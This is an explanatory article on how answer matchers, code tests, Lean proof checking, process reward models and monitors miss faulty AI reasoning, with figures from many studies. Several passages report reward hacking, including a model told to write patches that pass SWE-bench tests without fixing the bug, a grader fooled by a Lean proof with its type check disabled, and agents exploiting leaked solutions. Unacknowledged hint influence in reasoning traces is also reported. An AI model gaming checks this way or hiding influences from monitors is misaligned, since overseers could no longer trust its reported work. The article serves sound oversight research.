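# Residual failures in layered oversight of AI reasoning

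## What the checks are and what a residual failure is

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually work through a hard problem in writing before they answer it, producing a reasoning trace. Developers check traces and final answers with programs that compare answers with a key, test suites that run code, proof checkers, and other AI models that read the reasoning for mistakes. Each check catches some faulty reasoning and misses some. A faulty trace that gets past all of them is a residual failure. Nobody sees a residual failure as it happens, so developers have to infer the number from what they know about the checks and the work being checked.

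### A wrong step and a right answer

One physics question was about which group of parameters in a model of a violin changes when the player fits a mute to the bridge, and whether the last parameter in the group, a resonance frequency, goes up or down. The AI model answered "down", but argued for this by saying that an amplitude, a different parameter in the group, decreases. The answer was still right, because the mute adds mass, which lowers the frequency too.

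The case comes from *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 237 step-by-step solutions from three leading models and recorded whether each final answer was correct and which step, if any, was the first false one. They found 130 sound traces, 83 with a wrong answer, and 24 with a correct answer but a false step, so roughly one in six correct answers came with a mistake. Most of these mistakes did little damage because the model repaired them later, made them in a side remark, or made a numerical slip too small to change the result. Only two of the 24, including the violin case, invalidated the argument that the answer depended on.

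Figures are higher in other settings. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained very small models on synthetic school arithmetic, where a program can verify every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid traces, and more than half of those traces passed every check of syntax and arithmetic. They failed because they used the wrong quantities. For example, a trace might add the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands when both happen to be 21. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning from supplied documents, 49.5% of the traces with at least one step unfaithful to the source still reached the correct answer. Sometimes the model filled a gap from memory and happened to be right, and sometimes it corrected itself partway.

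These percentages are hard to compare because researchers disagree about what makes a trace faulty. Yeadon and colleagues count any false claim, including one the model later takes back, but not a plausible claim that lacks a proof. *InT* (2026) counts only a "critical error", one from which later steps do not recover. The audit prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) is stricter and also treats guessing and skipped steps as flaws. Eight of the 24 hidden errors in the physics set were in exploratory passages or in steps that the model explicitly repaired, and most of these would not count under the *InT* rule. The ground truth about a trace, meaning the correct verdict as far as a trusted source can establish it, therefore depends on how researchers define a fault.

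### The kinds of check

Outcome verifiers check only the result. An answer matcher extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form, compares it with a reference answer and returns pass or fail. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. Developers use both to score models on benchmarks and, above all, to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model makes many attempts and attempts like the rewarded ones become more likely. Tests can also screen candidate programs before anyone uses them. An answer matcher helps little in deployment, because users' new questions have no reference answers.

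A proof checker such as Lean reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows the rules of the system. It needs no answer key, so it can work both in training and in use. Its guarantee covers only the formal statement. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, points out that Lean does not certify that this statement expresses the intended problem.

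A process reward model, or PRM, is a trained model that reads the problem and the steps so far and returns a score for each step, typically between 0 and 1. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two main uses for these scores. Developers use them to rank or search among candidate solutions while a model is answering, or as rewards in training.

A judge model is a language model instructed to assess another model's work. It reads the question and the response, sometimes with a reference answer or a list of criteria, and returns a verdict, a grade or a preference between two responses. Developers use judges to supply rewards for tasks with no single right answer, to grade benchmark answers and to pick the best of several drafts.

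Monitors check a model's reasoning or internal activity for signs of problems other than a wrong answer, such as a plan to cheat on a test. They return a flag or a suspicion score and are used mainly in deployment, though developers can also run them during training. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) distinguishes them from PRMs on the grounds that step evaluators treat errors as honest mistakes and were not designed for manipulated or unsafe reasoning. Monitors are harder to distinguish from judge models. Yeadon and colleagues call their eight checking models monitors, although the task was to find false steps in physics, which is normally a judge's task.

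Any of these checks can also return no verdict. *VerifierBench* (2026), a test of automatically written verifiers, puts time-outs, crashes and malformed output in a separate category. Such failures can be common. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with judge models in which 9.7% of the judges' outputs had no usable label. If a system lets traces through without a verdict, they should count as accepted.

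### Why developers use several at once

Stacking imperfect safeguards is an idea from safety engineering, where it is called defence in depth. Nuclear regulators in the United States ask for several independent layers of protection, so that if one fire suppression system fails, another backs it up. James Reason's picture of this idea is the best known, and *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes it as a series of barriers with holes. Harm gets through when the holes happen to line up.

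The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends the same approach for AI and compares it with infection control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together give protection that none gives alone. There are two more specific grounds for using it on reasoning. First, people cannot read everything. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that direct human evaluation grows more expensive as traces get longer, and that evaluators may need AI help themselves on tasks near or above expert level. Second, the automatic checks examine different things. An answer matcher is bound to accept the violin trace, while a PRM or a judge at least receives the faulty sentence as input.

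How much layered checks protect depends on whether the layers fail on different cases. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) calls it a "key unanswered question" whether the layers around AI agents fail independently enough to give real assurance.

### Miss rate and false alarm rate

A check that accepts or rejects traces has a miss rate, which is the share of faulty traces it accepts, and a false alarm rate, which is the share of sound traces it rejects. When several checks are used, the joint miss rate is the share of faulty traces that every check accepts. Those traces are the residual failures. The section "How the misses of several checks combine" covers how the joint rate relates to the single rates.

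The literature uses other, conflicting names for these quantities. In work on training rewards, a "positive" is a response that the verifier accepts, so Gupta and Joshi call a miss a false positive. In work on monitoring, a "positive" is a trace that the monitor flags, so a false positive is a false alarm.

A monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate mean little without each other. Without a reference answer, the weakest monitor in the physics study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, missed only 2.8% of the faulty traces, but that was because it flagged nearly every trace, including 92% of the sound ones. The strongest, Anthropic's Fable 5, missed 27.4% of the faulty traces and flagged 3.9% of the sound ones.

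Many evaluations report accuracy instead, the share of all verdicts that are right. If f is the share of faulty traces, m the miss rate and a the false alarm rate, then

accuracy = f(1 − m) + (1 − f)(1 − a).

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) gives an equivalent formula. When faulty work is rare, f is small and the miss rate has little effect on accuracy. Jain and colleagues had 14 language models, released between 2023 and 2025, judge feedback on students' faulty Python programs, and compared the verdicts with those of human experts. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback and rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge at those limits misses three quarters of the invalid feedback and is still about 91% accurate, while a judge that accepts everything is 92.5% accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback,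 more than twice the usual share, but it also rejected more of the valid feedback. Its accuracy on the same mix works out to about 82%, so choosing a judge by accuracy would rank it below one that accepts everything.

A common fix is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty traces that the check rejects and the share of sound traces that it accepts. *VerifierBench* rescales it so that a check that always gives the same verdict scores zero. Balanced accuracy corrects for rarity, but it can still hide a whole class of errors. Yeadon and colleagues calculated that only comparing answers would score 0.888 on their data, higher than the 0.844 Fable 5 scored by reading the reasoning without the answer. The comparison caught all 83 traces with wrong answers but none of the 24 with hidden errors. For oversight, the relevant number is therefore the probability that a check accepts faulty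 work, measured separately for each kind of error where the data allow it.

### One check, two workloads

Suppose a developer runs a single check on 1,000 traces, of which 200 are faulty. The check misses 10% of the faulty traces and rejects 5% of the sound ones. It accepts 20 faulty traces and 760 sound ones, so 2.6% of the 780 traces it accepts are faulty. Now suppose the problems get harder and half of the traces are faulty, but the check's two error rates stay the same.

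| | 200 of 1,000 faulty | 500 of 1,000 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty traces accepted | 20 | 50 |
| Sound traces accepted | 760 | 475 |
| All traces accepted | 780 | 525 |
| Faulty share of accepted traces | 2.6% | 9.5% |
| Accuracy of the check | 94% | 92.5% |

The residue among accepted traces nearly quadruples, while accuracy hardly changes. This residue, the faulty share of accepted work, is fm / (fm + (1 − f)(1 − a)) in the symbols above. The miss rate depends on the check and the kind of error, whereas the residue also depends on who produced the work and how hard it was. In the physics study, where 45% of traces contained an error, Fable 5's rates mean that about 19% of the traces it passed were faulty.

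The share of work that a check accepts is no substitute for these figures. In the example, the check accepts 78% of the traces when 80% are sound and 52.5% when 50% are sound, so the acceptance rate understates quality on the easier work and overstates it on the harder work. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives this reversal for judge models in general.

The table is optimistic because it holds the miss rate fixed as the work changes, while real checks often get worse. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without a reference answer, rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one, so its miss rate rose from 32% to 83%.

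### Three senses of "unobserved"

People call an error unobserved for different reasons, and the remedies differ.

The definition of a residual failure requires only that no check flagged the error, so the mistake can be in plain view. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed a jury of three OpenAI models some computer code, another model's security analysis of it, and the reference answer. Human reviewers had found 34 of the analyses incorrect, but the jury labeled only 4 of those incorrect. One of the analyses the jury accepted claimed that stray null characters in a piece of text would make a program write past the end of its memory. The functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character, so the described fault cannot occur. Better checks would catch errors like this one.

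An error can also go unobserved because the trace has no label, meaning a trusted verdict on whether it is sound. Labels are expensive and open to dispute. In the physics study, experts managed to annotate 174 of the 237 traces. The experts and a separate panel of AI models agreed 79.3% of the time on whether a trace contained an error. When both named a first false step, they chose the same one in about half the cases. Of 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or physically defective. Hardly any trace has a label in deployment, so a developer cannot count misses directly and has to use the methods in "Estimating the errors that no check caught".

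In the remaining sense, the trace does not contain the evidence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 11.8% of cases where a misleading hint had influenced a model's answer, neither the thinking text nor the answer acknowledged the hint. Reading the same text more carefully would not reveal an acknowledgement, though a check on the model's internal activity might detect the influence. How much evidence is missing also depends on which text the monitor gets. A monitor with only the final answer text would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the thinking text did acknowledge the hint. Li and colleagues also warn that a developer who releases a summary instead of the raw trace may remove the hedging and backtracking that a monitor needs.

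*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) divides a monitor's error in the same way, into an "information gap" (evidence that the monitor lacks) and an "elicitation error" (evidence that it has but fails to use), and expects the second to be larger with current models. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, offer some support for this from 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. In 72% of the runs, the record contained something that contradicted the error before the failure occurred, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in only 31% of all the runs. A language model annotated the runs, and no human checked its consistency. The runs were also known failures from public collections, where errors that leave no evidence are probably rarer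 than among unnoticed failures.

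## Answer checks, tests and proof checkers

Answer matchers, test suites and proof checkers follow fixed rules. They compare a model's work with an answer key, a set of tests or a formal statement that a person or another model wrote beforehand. Faulty work gets through when the key, the tests or the statement is wrong, or when the fault is in a part of the work that the comparison does not cover.

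### Matching an answer

An answer matcher usually finds the final answer by searching for a marker specified in the prompt, such as square brackets. It may standardise the answer by removing spaces and units or converting 1/2 to 0.5. It then compares the answer with the reference answer, either character by character or using algebra software that recognises x(x + 1) and x² + x as equivalent.

A pass shows that the two answers agree under those rules. The answer may still be false, because keys can be wrong, as Yeadon and colleagues found for some of their physics questions. A pass also doesn't establish that the steps before the answer are correct. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives an example in which a model that has to find 15% of 80 writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2, states that 80 × 0.2 = 12, and answers 12. The multiplier should be 0.15, and 80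 × 0.2 is 16, so the two errors cancel.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured how much a check of the result reveals about the reasons for it. They used access policies, the rules for allowing or blocking an AI agent's actions, because a program can calculate exactly which facts of a case settle each decision. For 60 cases, they generated explanations that ranged from accurate to padded or irrelevant, and calculated each check's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half. A check that read only the decision had a selection error of 0.504, about chance, because good and bad explanations both came with the right decision. An answer matcher therefore gives no information about which traces with correct answers are sound, and the number of hidden errors it lets through depends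 entirely on how often the model is right for the wrong reasons.

Matchers also reject correct answers. A model may leave out the marker, so that the matcher finds no answer or picks up a number from the middle of the working. It may also write "3 or −3" where the key has "±3" and the matcher has no rule that equates the two. If the key is wrong, the matcher rejects the right answer and accepts any trace that repeats the key's mistake. False alarms do not themselves create residual failures, but they remove sound traces and so raise the share of accepted traces that are faulty. They may also do more harm than misses in training. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment on school mathematics problems in which randomly rejecting right answers was more damaging than randomly accepting wrong ones.

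### Right answers from unsound reasoning

In competition mathematics, the gap between correct answers and sound reasoning can be very wide. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathOlympiadEval, a dataset of 204 problems. It has 86 from the preliminary round of the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad, 62 from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and 56 from OpenMathReasoning, NVIDIA's published collection of problems and solutions. Across the dataset, 58 problems require a proof and 146 require an answer.

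Two open models trained with rewards for correct final answers, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote the solutions. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience then read them alongside the official solutions. They counted the reasoning as correct only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps. Each annotation went through three rounds of review, each by a different annotator. The table gives the results for the problems that require a final answer.

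| Source | Problems | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| IMO | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The models answered 80.1% of the problems correctly but reasoned soundly on only 39.7%. An answer matcher alone would have passed 59 unsound solutions, half of those it accepted. Guo and colleagues also write that 57.7% of the OpenMathReasoning solutions contain flaws, but in their results table 57.7% is the share of correct answers from that source that had sound reasoning (30 of 52), so the flawed share is 42.3%.

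The annotators' standard was strict. One of their error categories, "solution by guess", covers answers that a model reached by spotting a pattern in examples without proving that it holds in general. This matters most for olympiad problems. A question that asks for the largest possible value of something also requires an argument that nothing larger works, and a model can often find the value from small cases and skip the argument. The physics study did not count missing proofs as errors, which is one reason its figure for three leading models of 2026, about one in six correct answers, is so much lower. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B are also much older and weaker than those three. Because the two studies differ in subject, models and standard, comparing them does not establish how much of the improvement is real.

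The reported share is even higher for small models, but the measure is weaker. Advani collected 10,734 traces from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which are small enough to run on consumer hardware. The questions covered school arithmetic, general science, and facts that the model had to combine from several documents. Depending on the model, between 50% and 69% of the correct answers had flawed reasoning. Across individual pairs of model and task, the share ranged from 44.3% to 83.8%.

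Advani derived these figures from a "reasoning integrity score". Three judge models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) scored each step 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong, and a majority vote settled disagreements. A trace's score is the average over its steps, and a trace that scores below 0.8 counts as flawed.

Because step scores are averaged, the cut-off treats short and long traces differently. A two-step trace with one partly flawed step scores 0.75 and counts as flawed, however minor the flaw. A ten-step trace with one completely wrong step scores 0.9 and counts as sound, even if the whole conclusion rests on that step. The judges are another weakness. They agreed fairly well with each other on a sample of 500 steps (a kappa of 0.657, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but all three models could still differ from a human expert. Advani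 lists both problems among the study's limits. The 50–69% range is the share of correct answers whose written steps these judges scored low enough to count as flawed. The share with an invalid argument may be well above or below that range.

### Running tests on code

SWE-bench, the most popular benchmark for repairing real software, uses tests to judge whether a model has fixed a bug. The model receives a bug report, called an issue, and the project's code from before the developers fixed the bug. It then writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. As *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains, the benchmark's software applies the patch, adds the tests that came with the developers' fix, and runs the test files that those additions changed. If all of them pass, the patch counts as correct. SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI curated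 for quality, uses the same procedure.

Passing the tests shows that the program behaved as expected on the inputs in those files. The program may still fail on other inputs, and the patch may have broken a function that the selected files do not test. In one case from the same study, a geometry function in SymPy, a mathematics library, crashed unexpectedly. An AI-written patch passed the tests, but an extra test with complex coordinates showed that the patch, unlike the developers' fix, no longer raised an error where it should.

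*SWE-Bench+* (2024) re-examined the patches that one GPT-4 agent had used to pass SWE-bench. The agent's score fell from 12.47% to 5.49% when suspicious fixes were excluded. Weak tests explain only part of the fall. They let through the patches that were wrong, incomplete, or in files unrelated to the real fix, which were about 31% of those that passed. For another third, the issue text already contained the solution, which better tests would not change.

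Arunkumar and colleagues quote a finding that 28.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks accept an incorrect patch. The figure comes from Rajan (2026), *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*. The first version of that audit, from June 2026, put the rate at 28.6% (14 of 49 tasks), and the November version lowered it to 22.4%.

Rajan gave an attacking language model the issue, the tests and the opening lines of the real fix, and told it to write patches that pass the tests without solving the issue. The June figure included every task on which one of the model's patches passed. For the November version, Rajan also compared the passing patches with the real fix, first by their text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. On three of the 14 tasks, the model had passed only by submitting the real fix, sometimes line for line. On the other 11, a patch that behaves differently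 from the real fix passed the tests.

Even the corrected rate depends on the attacker model. It rose to 57.8% when Rajan repeated the audit with Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead of the older Claude Sonnet 4. The sample covered only 49 tasks, from two of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. In addition, a patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix can be a legitimate alternative. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes lowers the rates to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

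These figures measure what gets past the tests when a model is trying to beat them. Rajan also examined patches from models that were simply doing the task and found far fewer wrong ones.

| What Rajan counted | Result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified tasks that accept a differing patch, Sonnet 4 as attacker | 22.4% of 49 |
| The same, Sonnet 5.5 as attacker | 57.8% of 49 |
| The same, Sonnet 5.5 without sight of the real fix | 32.0% of 49 |
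| Wrong fixes among passing patches in the SWE-smith training data | 6.9% of 873 |
| Wrong fixes among passing patches in the Open-SWE-Traces training data | 2.3% of 384 |
| Wrong fixes among passing patches by top models on the DeepSWE benchmark | 0.9% of 1,344 |

The upper three rows give shares of tasks. The lower three give the faulty share of accepted work, which the previous section called the residue. None of these figures is a miss rate, because calculating one would also require the number of wrong patches that the tests rejected. Many of the wrong fixes in the lower rows are ordinary incomplete work. One patch was supposed to load 589 components of a text-processing library but loaded only 400. Another was supposed to make a sampling function shuffle its output, but the function still returned unshuffled items on the example given in the issue.

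The lower rows are probably underestimates, though it is hard to say by how much. Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if there was a difference in behaviour on a stated requirement and AI reviewers then judged the patch to be at fault. The SWE-smith figure rests on one reviewer's verdicts (a second reviewer agreed on 56 of the 60 patches), while the other two figures required several reviewers to agree. No person labeled any of these cases. Another audit that Rajan cites, TestJack, writes new tests aimed at requirements that a patch may violate, and keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it. It refuted 43.5% of the passing DeepSWE runs it examined, against Rajan's 0.9%. The two audits covered different models and runs and used different rules of confirmation, but their estimates differ by a factor of nearly fifty, so nobody yet knows how many passing runs on this benchmark contain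 wrong code.

Test suites also reject correct work. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. The rate for all 500 tasks is presumably lower, because broken tests make a task look hard and are therefore likely to be more common among hard tasks.

Adding tests to catch more errors can also cause more correct fixes to be rejected. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block the wrong patches, 65 of the 105 that gave a pass or fail result failed on the real fix. Some had a wrong import path, and others asserted the opposite of the function's documented behavior. The remedy is to run each new test on the reference solution first and discard it if the reference fails. With this check, Rajan's system produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data. A test that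 the reference solution passes can still be useless, because the wrong patch may pass it too.

Careful manual repair also leaves some tests that accept wrong patches. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then tried to get wrong patches accepted on a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version, with one attempt per task in each of two settings, and succeeded on 23 of them.

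A failed attack is also weak evidence that the tests are sound. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark that grades scientific outputs such as fitted parameters, an AI agent spent up to an hour on each of 61 tasks trying to fool the graders and never succeeded. Rajan then tried the simpler approach of corrupting the reference outputs in known ways and submitting them. Five of the 40 graders accepted results that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks to a table with the locations missing.

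Passing even an adequate test can be weak evidence if the model had access to the answer. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of AI agents by reinforcement learning, describes 305 fixes to 114 training environments during a single run. In one public environment, the project's version history contained the real solution, and in another, the feedback revealed the names of hidden tests. The developers had audited the environments before training, but they write that the real test came during training, when increasingly capable agents tried to maximise reward.

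### Checking a formal proof

To check a claim in Lean, someone first writes it as a formal statement, using definitions from Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, or new ones. A person or a model then writes the proof, mostly by calling tactics, which are small programs that fill in routine steps. Lean turns this into a single proof object in which every inference is explicit. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the object only if each inference follows from the rules of the logic, the axioms, or results that the kernel has already accepted. The kernel therefore rejects any invalid inference, whether it came from a faulty tactic or a model's mistake.

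Proof checking is a much stronger check than answer checks or tests. A test suite covers a handful of inputs, whereas a proof that every number has some property covers all numbers, and the kernel examines every step. The proof's validity also doesn't depend on how the model found it, so a reasoning trace full of guesses and wrong turns may still end in a valid proof.

The guarantee holds only if the file contains no shortcuts. The keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that one "sorry" in a lemma lets through everything that builds on that lemma. A tactic called native_decide passes part of the verification to the compiler, so readers must also trust the compiler, which has far more code than the kernel. A file can also declare new axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Anyone can search a file for these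 shortcuts. The software around Lean also needs checking. In a task on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.1, Rajan found that the grader accepted a Lean proof that had disabled the kernel's type check.

A proof that passes under these conditions is correct for the statement as formalised, but a person has to check whether that statement expresses the claim in the paper. Mistakes are easy to make. Suppose someone wants to prove a theorem about all numbers greater than 10 and accidentally requires the numbers to be greater than 10 and less than 5. No number meets both conditions, so every conclusion holds trivially and Lean accepts the proof. Definitions can cause subtler errors. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, because they cannot be negative, so a statement that relies on ordinary subtraction means something else. noze's article calls the result of such an error "a theorem that is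 true and off target". Lean doesn't warn about these errors because the proof itself is valid.

The amount of reading this takes varies a great deal. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) discusses a theorem from OpenAI that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The proof takes 199 pages, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the zeta function. A specialist can check the nine lines in minutes and leave the proof to Lean. If Mathlib lacks a field's basic objects, the author has to define them, and a reader has to check every definition the statement depends on.

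The other gap is that Lean checks only the parts of a paper that someone has formalised. A paper usually contains more than its main theorem, including further results, corollaries, examples, and claims about what the theorem implies. Checking a formalised proof also does not verify the written version, which may argue differently from the Lean file and contain its own mistakes.

### OpenAI's mathematics releases

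Two releases in 2026 show how much coverage can vary. On August 1, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had been open for at least ten years. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), all ten came with Lean proofs, and the repository listed no uses of "sorry". noze's article confirms that the ten main files contain no "sorry" and adds that they declare no new axioms and do not use native_decide. "Sorry" appears only in a separate folder of challenge files for rechecking the proofs.

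On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all produced by an unreleased model. By OpenAI's account, the model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. This time the company published Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promised to add more (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof by October 10, and that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a catalogue of the release's results in theoretical computer science and related fields, quotes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

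On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers and noted this on the repository's history page, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One of the three had a wrong sign in an argument, and this also undermined a construction that the other two depended on. Lean's kernel would have rejected this kind of mistake, because a line with the wrong sign does not follow from the line before it. The argument as written therefore cannot have had a complete Lean proof.

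The two dependent papers are harder for human readers to check. A reader who took the borrowed construction as given could have gone through either paper line by line and found every step correct. A Lean file would have made the dependence visible, because it would have needed either a proof of the construction or an explicit assumption in its place. Other papers in the release also depend on its new results. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the release that nobody had confirmed by October 10. Four papers in the release cite the zeta function theorem, which they can safely rely on because it has a Lean proof that an outside programmer has rerun.

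By the same date, 14 other proofs had needed repairs. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research mathematics, and the theorem usually still holds after a repair. Outsiders have little to examine besides the manuscripts, because OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

The number of attempts also affects how many false results are released. The model worked on about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI released no results for most of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that on 1% of the problems it failed to solve, the model wrote a false proof convincing enough to pass OpenAI's selection. The release would then contain about 36 false results. Results with complete Lean proofs can't be false if their formal statements are faithful, so all 36 would be among the roughly 216 results without such proofs, and about one in six of those would be false. The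 true rate may be much lower than 1%. The three withdrawals and 14 repairs aren't enough to determine it, because they include only the errors found in the first four days.

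## Process reward models

Process reward models (PRMs) score each step of a trace, so they can catch flawed reasoning that ends in the right result. A PRM learns what a bad step looks like from labelled examples, so the errors it misses depend heavily on where the labels came from. Its misses also depend on how developers divide a trace into steps and combine the step scores into a verdict.

### Splitting and labelling

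Most developers split a model's reasoning into steps at blank lines. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, point out that this can split a derivation or a piece of code, and that it works badly for models that rarely leave blank lines. A language model can insert the breaks instead, but it places them differently from run to run and sometimes alters the text.

Each step then needs a label. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI researchers had people judge the steps, producing the PRM800K dataset. Human labels are good but expensive. Math-Shepherd, another early project, replaced the people with sampling. A model writes several continuations from a given step, and a program counts how many reach the reference answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) sampled eight continuations per step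 for the PRMs of Alibaba's Qwen team and labelled a step sound if at least one reached the right answer.

Suppose a problem asks for the cost of four $12 tickets after a $6 discount. The correct answer is $42. A trace begins with "4 × 12 = 46". Of eight continuations, seven subtract 6 from 46 and answer 40. The eighth adds up the four prices again, gets 48 and answers 42. Because one continuation reaches the correct answer, the false step gets the label "sound".

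If the model recovers from an error 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight continuations recovers is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, and the wrong step is then labeled "correct". Conversely, if a problem is so hard that the model finishes correctly only 10% of the time even from a sound step, all eight continuations fail 43% of the time, and the sound step is labeled "wrong". Counting successes cannot distinguish these two cases because the success rate is the same in both. *SCAN* (2025) explains that a PRM trained on such labels estimates how likely the continuing model is to reach the right answer from that point, not whether the step is correct.

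*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that steps with very few successful continuations behave in training like bad steps mislabeled as good, which suggests requiring more successes before labeling a step good. But when Zhang and colleagues raised the required number, their PRMs got worse, presumably because the stricter rule mislabels more sound steps on hard problems.

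In the third method, a stronger language model judges each step. Zhang and colleagues compared all three methods on ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the first false step. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty solutions in which the PRM finds the first false step and the share of sound solutions that it accepts. The table also gives both shares for Omni-MATH, a set of hard problems within ProcessBench. The last column shows how often the PRM picked a solution with the right answer from eight candidates, averaged over seven other benchmarks.

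| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Omni-MATH: first error found | Omni-MATH: sound solutions accepted | Right answer picked from eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 4.0% | 95.0% | 64.3% |
| Sampling (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 12.1% | 54.4% | 65.9% |
| Judge model (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 22.3% | 95.4% | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% | 64.9% |

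The PRM trained on human labels detected errors best, with the least data, but the one trained on Qwen's sampled labels ranks first in the last column. The test in that column gives a PRM no credit for rejecting a right answer with a faulty argument, so a developer who relies on it may choose a PRM that misses more hidden errors.

Zhang and colleagues trained their released PRMs only on examples where sampling and a judge model agreed on the location of the first error. In their experiments, this filter discarded about 60% of the data, and training on the rest matched the results of using judge labels alone. An error that both methods miss is still labeled correct in the training data.

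A PRM adds most to an answer matcher when a trace contains a wrong step but reaches the right answer. ProcessBench contains 521 such traces. In the pooled published results, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B found the error in about two thirds of them, the PRM trained on human labels in one third, and the original Math-Shepherd model in 14%. Some PRMs largely duplicate the answer check. Four of the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

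### From step scores to a verdict

The developer needs a rule that turns the step scores into a single number or verdict. Common choices are the lowest score, the last score, the mean and the product. The developer can also reject a trace if any step scores below a threshold, which is the same as applying that threshold to the lowest score. The invented examples below show how much the choice matters.

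| Trace | Step scores | Lowest | Last | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clear error | 0.95, 0.30, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Several doubtful steps | 0.70 five times | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Long and sound | 0.93 ten times | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.48 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the last score and the mean both accept the first trace, although the PRM gave the faulty step a low score. The lowest score rejects that trace but accepts the second, in which no single step scores below the cut-off. The product rejects both, but it also rejects the long sound trace, because each extra step with a score below 1 lowers the product.

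*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) uses the lowest score, on the reasoning that one false step invalidates a proof, even though the mean did slightly better in its tests. The right rule also depends on the training labels. A PRM trained on sampled continuations estimates the chance of eventual success, so its last score already reflects the whole trace. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for such PRMs, while the product and the lowest score worked better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. An overseer who sees only the last score loses the most information, because a trace's score can recover after an error.

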